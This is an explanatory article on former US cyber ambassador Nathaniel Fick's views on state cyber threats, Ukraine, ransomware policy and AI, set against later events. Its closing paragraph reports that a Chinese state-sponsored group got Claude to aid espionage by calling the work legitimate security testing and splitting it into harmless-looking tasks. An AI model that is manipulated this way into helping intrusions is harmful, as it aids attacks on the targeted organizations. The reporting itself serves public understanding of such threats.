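# Nathaniel Fick on AI and cyber threats from state actors

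## Who Fick is and how Fick described cyber conflict by early 2023

Nathaniel Fick is an American technology executive and investor who served as the first US ambassador at large for cyberspace and digital policy from September 2022 to January 2025. The post made him the State Department's senior official on cyber conflict, in which governments use computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage one another. He worked in the security industry before his appointment and moved into investment after leaving office.

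Fick became chief executive of Endgame, a cybersecurity contractor near Washington, in late 2012. Until then, according to the Forbes profile *Inside Endgame* (Greenberg, 2014), the company had built and sold "zero-day exploits", code that abuses a flaw nobody has yet identified, to military and intelligence customers including the National Security Agency (NSA). Fick stopped that trade, which he called "a crummy business to be in", and turned the firm toward defensive products for commercial buyers. The software company Elastic bought Endgame for $234 million (Elastic, 2019), and Fick went on to run Elastic's security business. In December 2025 Cerberus, an investment firm with about $70 billion in assets, named him chief strategy officer for equities (Cerberus, 2025). The Center for a New American Security, a think tank he led from 2009 to 2012, lists him as a distinguished senior fellow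 on its page *Nathaniel Fick*. His background in selling security software and his current work investing in national security companies are relevant when he credits private vendors with much of Ukraine's defense.

### What the cyber bureau controlled

The State Department set up Fick's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in April 2022. The small bureau had about $24 million and 108 positions in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024, according to *Cyber Diplomacy*, Love-Grayer's (2025) testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Its three policy units dealt with security in cyberspace, communications networks and digital freedom, and it worked mainly through negotiation, coalitions, training and foreign assistance. Elsewhere in the department, the bureau for narcotics and law enforcement led on cybercrime, and an office under the Secretary of State led strategy on artificial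 intelligence (AI), though Fick also counted AI diplomacy in his own portfolio.

Fick did not direct offensive cyber operations. When a reporter asked in April 2023 what the United States might attack if it spared civilian infrastructure, he began his answer by saying he was "not an offensive cyber targeter", according to the Defense Writers Group transcript (2023). He did have some input, and said he met regularly with defense counterparts so that foreign policy considerations entered the planning at the beginning and not "right at the end".

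### The model of cyber conflict

A state actor is a government body, or a group working for one, that carries out cyber operations. State actors often get in through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Governments worry most about attacks on critical infrastructure, the systems a society depends on, such as power, water, transport and telecommunications. The offense-defense balance describes whether a given state of technology makes attacking or defending easier and cheaper. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making potential attackers expect to lose more than they would gain.

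Fick discussed his views at length on 14 March 2023 in a public conversation with the journalist Amna Nawaz, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Advancing Cyber Diplomacy* (2023). He began by objecting to treating cyberattacks like thunderstorms, because they are carried out by people with "resources and training and campaign planning behind them". He said an organization should therefore handle cyber risk as it handles other risks, by accepting some of it, reducing some through staff, process and technology, and transferring some to an insurer.

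Nawaz then asked whether American help to Ukraine was purely defensive or also punitive. Fick replied with a comparison from his years in business, saying that attacking and defending computer networks is "a lot more like soccer" than like American football. In football, play stops before the teams swap roles, whereas in soccer possession can change at any second. On this view, operations lie on a continuum from defensive to offensive, and those near the middle are hard to classify. By using the analogy, Fick also avoided saying what the United States was doing. The analogy is about how to classify operations and is compatible with any view of whether offense or defense has the advantage.

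A month later Fick drew a much firmer line between defense and offense. "Hunting is defensive, not offensive," he told the Defense Writers Group. He was referring to hunt forward operations, in which US teams search an ally's networks for intruders at that ally's invitation. Nawaz had mentioned one such deployment to Ukraine in late 2021. Fick argued that the work is defensive because it follows the host nation's wishes and aims to clean and secure its networks. This is consistent with the continuum if consent and ownership of the network make an operation defensive, whatever techniques the team uses. However, a team that finds an intruder's tools learns how the intruder works, and that knowledge is also useful to an attacker.

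Fick argued for helping other countries because, in a phrase he used in both settings, "risk federates". A weak network endangers the networks connected to it, so an insecure ministry in a seemingly remote country can become a route into a more important one. This was part of the reasoning behind American aid to Albania after an Iranian attack, and Fick named Costa Rica as a similar case. Connection also makes offensive tools dangerous to the people who release them. Fick said in March that a bomb explodes and is gone, while cyber capabilities stay in circulation, "like boomerangs spinning in the dark". He had inherited a business that sold such tools and closed it.

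Attribution means establishing, and saying publicly, who carried out a cyberattack. Fick held that the technical part had become much easier over the years, but that the political part could still be very hard because a government that names a culprit has to deal with the consequences. He wanted allies to be more assertive about attribution because states respond to attacks below the level of a use of force partly through courts, and a court needs a defendant whose identity is "forensically agreed upon and unimpeachable". He would not say exactly where that level lies. A cyberattack that kills hospital patients is clearly above it and an annoyance is clearly below it, with a good deal of ambiguity in between, some of it intentional.

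Fick looked to the UN framework for rules of conduct in cyberspace. The framework came out of two decades of slow negotiation, and UN member states have endorsed its nonbinding norms of responsible state behavior. State Department diplomats worked on it in two UN bodies, the Group of Governmental Experts and the Open-Ended Working Group, according to GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* (2024). Fick said the framework extends existing international law to cyberspace, sets out the voluntary norms, and adds confidence-building measures to prevent accidental escalation. He said Russia and China would rather write new law.

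In March, the political scientist Joseph Nye, one of Fick's former teachers, suggested from the audience that the norms agreed in 2015 now seemed to have been abandoned. Fick conceded to reporters in April that adversaries "tend not to care very much about our norms", even when they endorse them. Russia, as a member state, had endorsed the norms, but that did not prevent what it did in February 2022. Fick's modest defense of the framework was that it gives its supporters legitimacy when they object to a violation.

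### Ukraine as the main example

Fick returned to Ukraine more than to any other case. FCW's *U.S. cyberspace ambassador lays out technology’s role in geopolitical contests* (2023) reported that he was already citing it at a German Marshall Fund event in February 2023. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, many Western observers expected "all-out cyberattacks", in the words of the Atlantic Council (2025), but most of the damage they feared did not occur. Fick gave three reasons why Ukraine had held up: the government had moved its systems to the cloud, it had resilient satellite links, and software vendors had patched quickly.

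Fick dated Ukraine's move to the cloud too early. In March he said Ukraine had migrated "most of its enterprise" in the final weeks before the invasion, and in April he said it had migrated the "entire government enterprise". Ukraine's parliament allowed government data to leave the country's own data centers only a week before the invasion, according to Futurescot. Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine’s data to preserve its present and build its future* recounts that on the day of the invasion, staff of the company's cloud division met Ukrainian officials to discuss bringing in rugged storage devices to copy the data out. Months into the war, Amazon's migration was still "ongoing", with 61 government data transfers done. Data that Amazon didn't handle may have moved sooner, but a large part of the work clearly took place during the war.

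The migration still helped keep services running across 27 ministries, Futurescot reported. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told an audience in Las Vegas that "Russian missiles can't destroy the cloud", as quoted in Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022). Fick called the Ukrainian lessons "portable" in reply to a question that included a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but the timing of the migration matters for applying them elsewhere. Ukraine could start shipping storage devices across a friendly land border after the war had begun. An island could not count on that and would have to move its data beforehand, as Fick described Ukraine doing.

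Fick called satellite communications a "game-changer" without going into detail. Their resilience also had limits. Zetter's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* cites Washington Post reporting that Russian forces at times jammed Ukrainian communications and satellite networks so thoroughly that commanders had to travel to their troops to give orders. Jamming is electronic interference, not hacking, so it falls outside Fick's claim, but the effect on soldiers who lost their connection would have been much the same.

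Fick's argument relies mostly on the third reason. He said the Ukrainian government, its partners and the software companies formed a quick feedback loop, in which someone spotted an attack, the vendor adjusted its product, and the fix went out before the attack could spread. He spoke of "hundreds of millions of machines in Ukraine", which can't be right for a country of roughly 40 million people, but the mechanism is plausible for the kind of attack that was common in those weeks. MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) described how hackers used a wiper, a program that destroys data, against Windows computers in the Ukrainian government a few hours before the invasion. CyberScoop counted about half a dozen wiper attacks in the early part of the war. So Fick was right that the attacks happened. In March he said "It's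 that they didn't, generally, work", and in April he dropped the qualifier and said "They just didn't succeed."

### The Viasat attack

The attack on Viasat, an American company whose KA-SAT network supplied satellite internet across Europe, is the hardest case for the unqualified version. Its first stage began on the evening before the invasion. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reported the sequence as officials from Viasat and the NSA reconstructed it at a security conference. After repeated attempts, hackers logged in to a VPN, a remote-access system for administrators, at a management center in Turin. They moved on to servers that showed how many modems were online, and some hours later to a server that delivered software updates, which they used to send the wiper.

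The destructive commands overwrote key data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer join the network, as Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains. Meanwhile the hackers flooded the network with traffic from other modems, which kept legitimate ones from reconnecting. Between 40,000 and 45,000 modems went offline, including most of those active in Ukraine. In Germany the operators of 5,800 wind turbines lost their remote connection to them, although the turbines kept turning. Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems by the end of March.

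The attack worked technically, but its military effect is less clear, and the evidence comes largely from one person. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told reporters in March 2022 that there had been "a really huge loss in communications" at the start of the war, a phrase that was repeated around the world. When Zetter asked him about it later that year, Zhora said reporters had misunderstood him. He said the armed forces used satellite as a backup and landlines as their main channel, and that coordination had continued. Some of Zetter's readers objected that landlines do not reach the front, so a backup matters a great deal when the enemy jams the radios. Zhora stood by his account, and someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military added that it never had enough Viasat equipment for the loss to be huge. EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents,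 also concluded that the effect on military and police communications was limited. A wartime official has reasons to play down damage, but Zhora's second account is more specific than his first and probably closer to the truth.

The Viasat attack supports Fick's conclusion better than his explanation, because rapid patching would not have stopped it. The company first blamed a misconfigured VPN. At the conference, its security chief, Mark Colaluca, said it still did not know how the hackers had obtained access, only that they had not used a zero-day vulnerability or a default password. He also said that part of the attack needed little sophistication and that "a little bit more hygiene" could probably have mitigated it. If Ukraine's forces withstood the attack, it was because they had other ways to communicate.

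The case also complicates what Fick said about attribution. US analysts already believed in March 2022 that the hackers worked for Russian military intelligence, according to a Washington Post report cited by Euronews (2022). The United States and European governments publicly blamed Russia on 10 May, about eleven weeks after the attack. This delay looks like the gap Fick described between knowing who was responsible and saying so publicly. But the NSA's Kristina Walter said her agency had spent months on a definitive attribution, so at least some of the delay was still technical.

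When an audience member raised the Viasat attack in March 2023, Fick said that a destructive attack had spilled over Ukraine's borders "and then we didn't see any more". He credited NATO's unity, which he said had worked like a "circuit breaker". When Nawaz asked him to say more about the response, he answered, "Not really." That leaves his claim without public evidence, and there are other explanations for Russian restraint, or Russian failure. Another questioner, Kenneth Oye, asked whether the Russians were just bad at cyberattacks. Fick spoke of deterrence, decades of investment in defense, and old infrastructure that is too analog to hack, but did not address Russian skill.

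Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, attributed the limited impact of Russia's cyber operations to Russia's own offensive limitations as well as the defensive work of Ukraine and its partners, the particular context of the war and structural features of cyberspace. CSIS's *Cyber War and Ukraine* was closer to Fick's view. It called better-than-expected defenses the primary reason and traced them to Russian attacks that had put Ukraine on guard since 2014. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to copy Ukraine, because a more capable attacker might succeed against the same defenses if Russia failed through its own mistakes. In November 2023, CNA (2023) still found no clear consensus among experts on how to interpret the evidence.

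A month later, on 12 December 2023, a Russian cyberattack succeeded despite the three factors Fick had cited. Hackers wiped data from nearly all the systems of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and disabled about 40% of its infrastructure, according to International Relations Review's *Cyber Warfare in Russo-Ukrainian War*. Millions of people could not make calls and risked missing air-raid alerts. Maschmeyer (2024), in *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War*, judged that most cyber operations in the war had remained strategically inconsequential, with several exceptions, including the Viasat wiper. That is close to what Fick said in March 2023, as long as his qualifier "generally" is kept.

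## Ransomware and help for attacked governments, 2022 to 2024

Fick cited Albania and Costa Rica more often than any other cases except Ukraine. The United States helped both governments after cyberattacks in 2022. Iran attacked Albania, while a criminal gang attacked Costa Rica with ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that its operators can demand payment. Fick used both cases to argue that Washington needed a faster way to send cyber aid abroad.

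### Albania and Costa Rica

Fick said Iran launched the cyberattack because Albania had taken in the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, when American forces left Iraq. "The Iranians just thumped them," he told the Defense Writers Group in April 2023. The attack hit e-Albania, the portal where Albanians could register to vote, pay taxes and get driver's licenses. The United States had long urged governments to put such services online, partly to reduce corruption, so Albania was exposed because it had followed that advice.

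Fick went to Tirana with Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the United Nations, to remind Iran that Albania belongs to NATO and to organize help. The United States provided $25 million and brought in private companies to work with the Albanian government. By Fick's account, they got e-Albania back online, added basic security measures and then started longer-term training. Albania also appointed a national cyber coordinator. Fick worked on the response himself, and his account doesn't show that Albania could stop another attack.

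The gang that attacked Costa Rica, Conti, had ties to Russia. Costa Rica asked the United States for help, and in April 2023 Fick said American teams were doing "something pretty similar" there to the work in Albania. In an interview before the US election of November 2024, published as CyberScoop's *Deterrence in cyberspace is possible — and ‘urgent’ — amid ‘alarming’ hybrid attacks*, he called the country "a really interesting test case". He was talking mostly about what Costa Rica did after the attack. It became strict about which technology suppliers it would trust, hosted a conference to persuade its neighbors to do the same, and attracted companies that were moving their supply chains. The Cipher Brief's *How Trump's Foreign Aid Freeze Could Set Back U.S. Cybersecurity* likewise described Costa Rica as Washington's most vocal ally in the region on security issues involving China. The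 aid therefore seems to have helped the United States diplomatically, but Fick's remarks don't show whether Costa Rica's ministries are now harder to extort.

The same article attributed the two attacks to "Iran and Russia, respectively", which makes Conti's crime sound like a Russian state operation. A gang's ties to Russia do not show that the Russian government ordered the attack. The difference matters to diplomats because Fick could remind Iran about NATO, while a gang that wants money has little reason to listen. Victims can also find it hard to tell a criminal attack from a state one. At a December 2024 forum, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #48 The International Counter Ransomware Initiative* (2024), the German diplomat Nils Steinhoff warned that state actors might pose as ransomware gangs to hide sabotage, though Germany had not yet seen this.

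### The cyber aid fund

Fick told reporters in April 2023 that existing aid programs were designed for other purposes and could not keep pace with attackers. Much of the money also could not go to military or law enforcement bodies, which in many partner countries were "exactly the organizations" with cyber capability. He wanted a dedicated account for cyber, digital and emerging technology, and compared it to the one the United States had used for counterterrorism aid after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

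He said the right figure was not "$25 million times 192", which would repeat the Albania aid everywhere, and that ideally most of any increase would come out of other aid. Some useful help would cost almost nothing. For example, the US government already had written plans for protecting banks and railways, which a partner could edit instead of writing its own.

Congress created the fund, with $50 million, in the State Department's 2023 authorization act. In his *Statement for the Record* (2024) for a House subcommittee hearing on 17 January, Fick thanked Congress for the fund and called it "an important first step". The $50 million would pay for only two programs the size of Albania's, which helps explain why he told CyberScoop later that year that he wanted "a multiple increase" rather than another 10% or 20%.

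On 20 January 2025, in the month Fick left office, President Trump signed an order pausing foreign aid for 90 days, according to Cyber Daily's *Trump administration halts funding of Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy* (2025). The bureau's aid accounts had by then grown from $17 million to more than $90 million, and the freeze essentially brought the bureau to a standstill, The Cyber Post reported. The freeze shut down much of the new fund, according to The Cipher Brief. Planned work on cyberattack exercises and on moving countries' important data to the cloud stalled.

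The administration did unfreeze aid to Costa Rica, and it kept a program called FALCON, which sends private security companies to help a country recover from an attack. The State Department had modeled FALCON on the Albanian and Costa Rican responses, and Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations said it could mobilize help within days. Fick's argument for speed therefore fared better after the change of government than his argument for patient investment. The freeze also showed that a president can suspend even a dedicated account. Chris Painter, the top US cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, said the pause signaled that the United States was "not a necessarily dependable partner".

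The fund was still in the US Code in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Authorization of assistance and funding for cyberspace, digital connectivity, and related technologies*. The bureau was also offering grants again that year, including $4 million to promote AI adoption abroad, according to the State Department's *Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption (FAIIA)*. A bill from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee would have the bureau help foreign governments buy technology from the United States and its allies. This is closer to export promotion than to helping hacked ministries recover. Fick would probably not object to the goal itself, since his statement to the House listed American exports and jobs among the benefits of his bureau's work.

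### The Counter Ransomware Initiative

The Counter Ransomware Initiative is a US-initiated coalition of governments against ransomware. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, had recommended such a coalition in April 2021, according to IST's *The Ransomware Task Force at 5 Years*. The next month, a ransomware attack shut down the largest fuel pipeline system in the United States for six days. The White House's National Security Council organized the coalition's first meeting later that year, with more than 30 partners, according to ITPro's *Russia missing from US-organized international ransomware event*.

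Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, led the effort for the White House. Fick's bureau took part, and its second-ranking official, Jennifer Bachus, moderated the December 2024 forum. Fick seems to have said little about the Initiative in public. His written statement of January 2024 mentions neither the Initiative nor ransomware, although it covers North Korean cryptocurrency theft and help with responding to cyber incidents. The Initiative's record therefore tests a policy that Fick's bureau supported, and tests his own views only indirectly.

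Membership in the International Counter Ransomware Initiative grew from just over 30 in 2021 to 51 in November 2023, 68 in October 2024 and 74 in October 2025. Costa Rica joined after the Conti attack, as The Record's *Neuberger* reported, and the White House's *International Counter Ransomware Initiative 2024 Joint Statement* (2024) lists Albania as a member. To join, a government writes a letter of intent and becomes a member if nobody objects within 14 days.

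Members exchange information through several systems. Lithuania built one for sharing data about malicious software, Israel and the United Arab Emirates built another called Crystal Ball, and Australia built a portal. A member under attack can also ask the others for technical help. Computer Weekly reported that the United States launched a fund at the 2024 summit to make such help faster. Fick had described the same need a year earlier. Criminals collect ransoms in cryptocurrency but eventually have to convert them into ordinary currency, so in 2023 members agreed to apply international anti-money-laundering standards to the companies that handle the conversion.

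The best-known product of the 2023 summit was a joint statement that member governments should not pay ransoms. David Koh of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency explained its origin in CSIS's *A Discussion of the 2023 Counter Ransomware Initiative with DNSA Anne Neuberger* (2023). New Zealand had announced that its government would not pay, with a footnote for extenuating circumstances. Koh realized that Singapore had the same policy but put the exceptions first and never actually stated a refusal. Putting the refusal first produced a statement that some 50 governments could sign. Koh also said explicitly that the statement is "not a prohibition".

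FDD's *The Counter Ransomware Initiative Takes the Fight to Hackers* (2023) objected that loopholes and limited scope might make the pledge ineffective. The scope is the bigger problem, because most victims are businesses and the pledge covers only governments. Neuberger said that US entities had paid $1.3 billion in ransoms between mid-2022 and mid-2023, and a promise by the federal government not to pay would have prevented little of that. Britain went further on 3 December 2026, when it announced a legal ban on ransom payments by public bodies, including schools, councils and hospitals, and by operators of critical infrastructure (Jones, 2026, *UK to enact ransomware payments ban for public sector and critical infrastructure*). Other companies will still be able to pay, but medium-sized and large ones will have to report attacks.

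American leadership has become less visible since Fick and Neuberger left. The 2025 summit took place in Singapore, the first outside the United States, with the United States as one of five co-chairs, according to CSA's *Singapore Hosted the 5th Counter Ransomware Initiative Summit* (2025). It produced a summary, and 67 members endorsed guidance on protecting supply chains. The sixth summit, in October 2026, was again in Singapore and closed to the public. It ended without a published joint statement or even a summary, as Pérez-Alonso, Kate Pundyk and Han Kim noted in *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?* (2026). Membership stood at 76, the same number IST (2025) gave the previous December. The members may prefer to work quietly, but a coalition that relies on public pledges is somewhat weaker when it stops making them.

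### Attacks, payments and safe havens

The number of attacks has risen since the Initiative began. IST's *Q&A* (2024) counted 6,670 incidents in 2023, 73% more than in 2022. Some of that increase was a rebound, because the war in Ukraine had probably disrupted the gangs in 2022. But claimed attacks rose another 50% in 2025, according to the blockchain research company Chainalysis, and *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) reported new highs that quarter.

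Chainalysis counted more than $1.1 billion in ransomware payments worldwide in 2023, $892 million in 2024 and about $820 million in 2025. Payments probably did not fall in 2025, although The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* presented the last figure as a decline. Chainalysis raises its totals as it identifies more payments. Its first count for 2024 was $813 million, and it expects the 2025 total to reach $900 million. The counts may also be much too low, since the US government's $1.3 billion estimate for American victims alone is higher than the Chainalysis figure for the whole world in 2023, although the periods only partly overlap.

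A smaller share of victims now pays ransoms. Steinhoff put the share at about half in 2021 and a third in 2023, and Chainalysis put it at 28% in 2025. Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, cited a rate below 21% among cases that the security firm GuidePoint negotiated in the third quarter of 2026. But the security firm Proofpoint found that 54% of victims worldwide paid, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026). These companies study different groups of victims, so the decline within Chainalysis's data is more informative than any single percentage.

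It is hard to say how much of the decline is due to the Initiative. Steinhoff credited companies' better plans for keeping their business running. Neuberger said ransomware negotiators had seen companies with good backups recover in days, while those that paid for a decryption tool needed weeks. Companies can make backups without an international coalition. But Koh said the Initiative had pushed Singapore's own agencies, which did not naturally work together, to cooperate, and payment data would not show an effect like that.

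Backups are also becoming less useful because many gangs now threaten to publish stolen data instead of just locking it. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) described gangs that phone senior partners at law firms and trick them into giving up their files, without exploiting any software flaw. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) covered a report that linked criminals' use of AI to most attacks. Ransom totals leave out much of the harm. Steinhoff described an attack on a German regional IT provider that affected services such as child support for 1.7 million people, and the provider was still recovering 15 months later.

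A more basic objection is that many of the criminals live in countries outside the coalition. Russia was absent from the first meeting in 2021. The Initiative is open to any country prepared to hold ransomware criminals accountable and deny them safe haven, as Singapore's minister Josephine Teo explained in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 5th International Counter Ransomware Initiative* (2025). This rule made it easy for governments with very different politics to join, but the governments that offer safe haven have promised nothing. Elizabeth Vish of IST, who had worked in the State Department's cyber bureau, told the December 2024 forum that, for this reason, many of the criminals would probably never face prosecution, and that potential victims had to concentrate on defending themselves.

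Steinhoff answered that police can do a lot without arresting anyone. They can seize servers, cryptocurrency and decryption keys, as several countries did to the LockBit gang in February 2024. He rejected the comparison with whack-a-mole, and one of his figures supports him. Of the roughly 100 groups Germany tracks, 5% carry out about half of the attacks, so police only need to target a few. Such operations have continued, most recently against the KillSec group on 30 September 2026, according to Virtual Routes' *The long road to holding ransomware criminals accountable* (2026). But attacks reached new highs that quarter, and IST noted in 2024 that researchers disagreed about how well takedowns work.

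## What Fick said about AI in attack and defense, and what has happened since 2023

In April 2023, before ransomware gangs routinely used AI, the reporter Matt Beinart asked Fick whether it was helping attackers or defenders more. Fick did not pick a side, which fits his view that offense and defense lie on a continuum. He talked instead about competition in building AI. He told the Defense Writers Group that a great new firewall does not help anyone build a better one, but a capable AI system "does enable an even more capable AI system". An early lead therefore compounds, and a country that falls behind may find it "impossible to close a gap".

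### Compounding leads and the fifth model

Fick concluded that the United States should settle on norms for AI early. Around 2010, when the United States had a monopoly on drone technology, he had argued for rules that Americans would still accept once others had drones. He expected AI to spread too, because there was "a very limited ability to constrain the proliferation" of such technology. The two parts of his answer are compatible if followers keep improving while the leader stays ahead, but they are in tension because a country with an unassailable lead has less reason to worry about what its rivals will copy.

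The first step of the compounding argument now has good evidence. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. But competitors can still catch up with the leading companies. The best open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone run or modify them, are some months behind the best public models. The leaders' progress also helps their competitors, who can learn from what the leaders publish and how their products behave. Compounding may still appear later, since AI's share of research has become large only recently and the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released.

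Two months after that answer, Fick predicted that others would catch up quickly. Speaking at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, on 21 June 2023, he named Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as the leading companies. He then asked how long it would be before a less trustworthy company produced a fifth model of the same capability, or one was open sourced. "The best answer I can get is it's less than a year," he said, according to MeriTalk. The Record's *State Dept cyber ambassador calls for new AI regulations* presented this as a deadline for setting up rules. Fick did compare the moment to 1945 and say that governments could not wait until "1957", the year the International Atomic Energy Agency began work.

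Whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as a match. The leading model in June 2023 was OpenAI's GPT-4, which also powered Microsoft's main AI products, so Fick's four companies did not have four separate leading models. Meta released the open-weight Llama 2 within a month of the talk, but it was clearly weaker. In April 2024, ten months after the talk, people comparing anonymous answers on the website Chatbot Arena rated Command R+, an open-weight model from the Canadian company Cohere, about level with the original GPT-4. By then the leading companies had better models, and the first open-weight model broadly comparable to their current ones was probably Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, thirteen months after the talk. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in December with an open-weight model of similar strength. Fick's estimate was good, and it fits the record better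 than his worry about gaps that nobody can close.

For cyberattacks, the arrival of a good open-weight model matters more than how far it trails the best model, because an attacker does not need the strongest model to break into a badly maintained network. A company that runs its own model can also watch for misuse and close accounts, but nobody can do this for a copy on an attacker's computer.

### What Fick told the Senate

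At a hearing on 15 November 2023, transcribed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024), Senator James Risch warned in his opening statement that AI-powered attacks could overwhelm American defenses by rapidly finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. He said he would like to hear how AI could transform the cyber threat and what Fick was doing about it. Fick testified about governance, alliances and competition but never addressed the question. Risch didn't press him, and later asked whether anyone expected China or Russia to comply with voluntary rules.

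Fick answered that the voluntary commitments, which seven AI developers had agreed to at the White House in July, were for companies. He said they covered safety (keeping models from returning the most dangerous results), the security of the models themselves, and ways for people to recognize AI-generated content. He had defended this approach at the Hudson Institute because it was fast and would not slow innovation, and he called the commitments a starting point.

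He was much less hopeful about keeping the technology away from adversaries. He said controlling access to it was "somewhere between very difficult and impossible". He argued that if North Korea could develop nuclear weapons while poor, isolated and under sanctions, it would find sophisticated software much easier. He offered the committee three responses: innovating faster than rivals, restricting exports of the most advanced chips, and building a coalition behind norms so that violators would stand outside them. Export controls on chips are more likely to work than controls on software because chips are physical goods that few companies can make. They can slow the training of new models, but they do little about models that anyone can already download.

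Fick spoke more readily about China stealing AI than about China attacking with it. Asked about Chinese theft of intellectual property, he described "a very real threat to the security of our most advanced AI systems". In written answers to senators, he recommended building cybersecurity into AI systems by design. At the Hudson Institute, he had said disinformation was the near-term risk that concerned him most, but he was more deeply worried about autonomous weapons, biotechnology and, "to some extent", cybersecurity.

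### Deepfakes and "clean" war

In January 2024, Microsoft president Brad Smith asked Fick on his podcast about predictions for AI that ranged from saving the planet to killing everyone. Fick suggested discounting both extremes, along with people who are "patently talking their own book", as transcribed in Tools and Weapons' *U.S. Ambassador Nate Fick* (2024). He did not apply this advice to any particular prediction, and neither he nor Smith mentioned AI-enabled hacking while discussing it.

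Later that year he discussed deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI. He compared the public education needed against foreign influence operations to past campaigns about smoking, seat belts and helmets. He told CyberScoop that showing people a deepfake can help them understand how they could be fooled. He was talking about politics, but the advice also applies to hacking, because many intrusions begin when an employee trusts the wrong person. A single demonstration may not protect someone who is hoping for a job offer, however. North Korean hackers have since used AI to impersonate recruiters, according to Google research described by DiMolfetta (2026) in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*.

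On 12 November 2025, ten months after leaving office, Fick told an audience at Dartmouth College that people sometimes wrongly expect cyberwarfare to be "clean", or AI to let armies fight without killing people. "I don't buy it," he said, as quoted in Dartmouth's *Nathaniel Fick ’99 Discusses Cyber Threats, Military Career*. He called high-tech warfare "brutal and ugly and painful" and cited Ukraine as an example of how technology can strengthen a military campaign. This was a former Marine officer's judgment about war, which evidence about computer intrusions can't confirm or refute. It is consistent with his statement to the Senate two years earlier that lethal systems of any kind need "a human in the loop".

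In the same talk Fick said China was establishing access to American critical infrastructure that would let it do "destructive things in the event of a contingency". He did not say AI was involved, and he mostly left AI out of his other warnings about Chinese intruders, including the groups Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. He appears to have said almost nothing in public about AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, and any remarks he made about them in 2026 are hard to find. The evidence since 2025 is therefore more relevant to the question Beinart and Risch asked him than to any answer he gave.

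### Flaws written and flaws found

Fick's clearest claim about AI and defense was about software quality. At the Hudson Institute he criticized a "happy-go-lucky, laissez-faire software developer world" that lets vulnerabilities into its products. Writing better software was one of the uses of AI that excited him most, and he looked forward to seeing "the bug rate go way down". He connected this to the Biden administration's cybersecurity strategy, under which software makers would bear more of the cost of insecure products.

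More than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI. The increase doesn't show that Fick was wrong, because the records count flaws that somebody found and reported, including flaws that programmers wrote many years ago. The count would rise if AI searched old code more thoroughly, even if new code were getting better. Testing Fick's claim requires a different measure, such as the number of flaws per thousand lines of new code.

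Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, has interpreted the surge in a similar way. Starks (2026), in *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*, reported his view that AI had exposed hidden, long-standing flaws instead of creating new ones. If he is right, the surge consists partly of old flaws. Each fix permanently removes one, so the number left in use could eventually fall, as Fick hoped.

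Meanwhile, the number of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has roughly doubled, from no more than about 700 out of the 2025 total to about 1,400 out of 100,000. The share exploited has stayed near 1.4%. If the additional discoveries had been of no use to attackers, that share would have fallen by about half. This count does not measure damage, because a flaw used against one company counts the same as one used against thousands. The count may also rise, because attackers may still exploit some of the flaws recorded late in the year.

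Finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), in Infosecurity Magazine, covered VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws discovered by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4.3% of the 5,083 total were fixed. The real share may be somewhat higher if maintainers fixed flaws before anyone updated the ledger, and many of the reports may be recent. Even so, maintainers clearly have far more reports than they have been able to handle so far.

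Fick's account of Ukraine relied mostly on fast patching. AI speeds up the discovery of flaws, but people still have to check that a patch doesn't break anything, and organizations still have to install it. Making software companies liable for flaws, an idea that interests Fick, would give them more reason to hire people to fix them.

### AI in real operations

The day after Fick's Dartmouth talk, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude for espionage. The company had detected the campaign in September 2025. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. They got Claude to help by telling it the work was legitimate security testing and by splitting it into small tasks that looked harmless.

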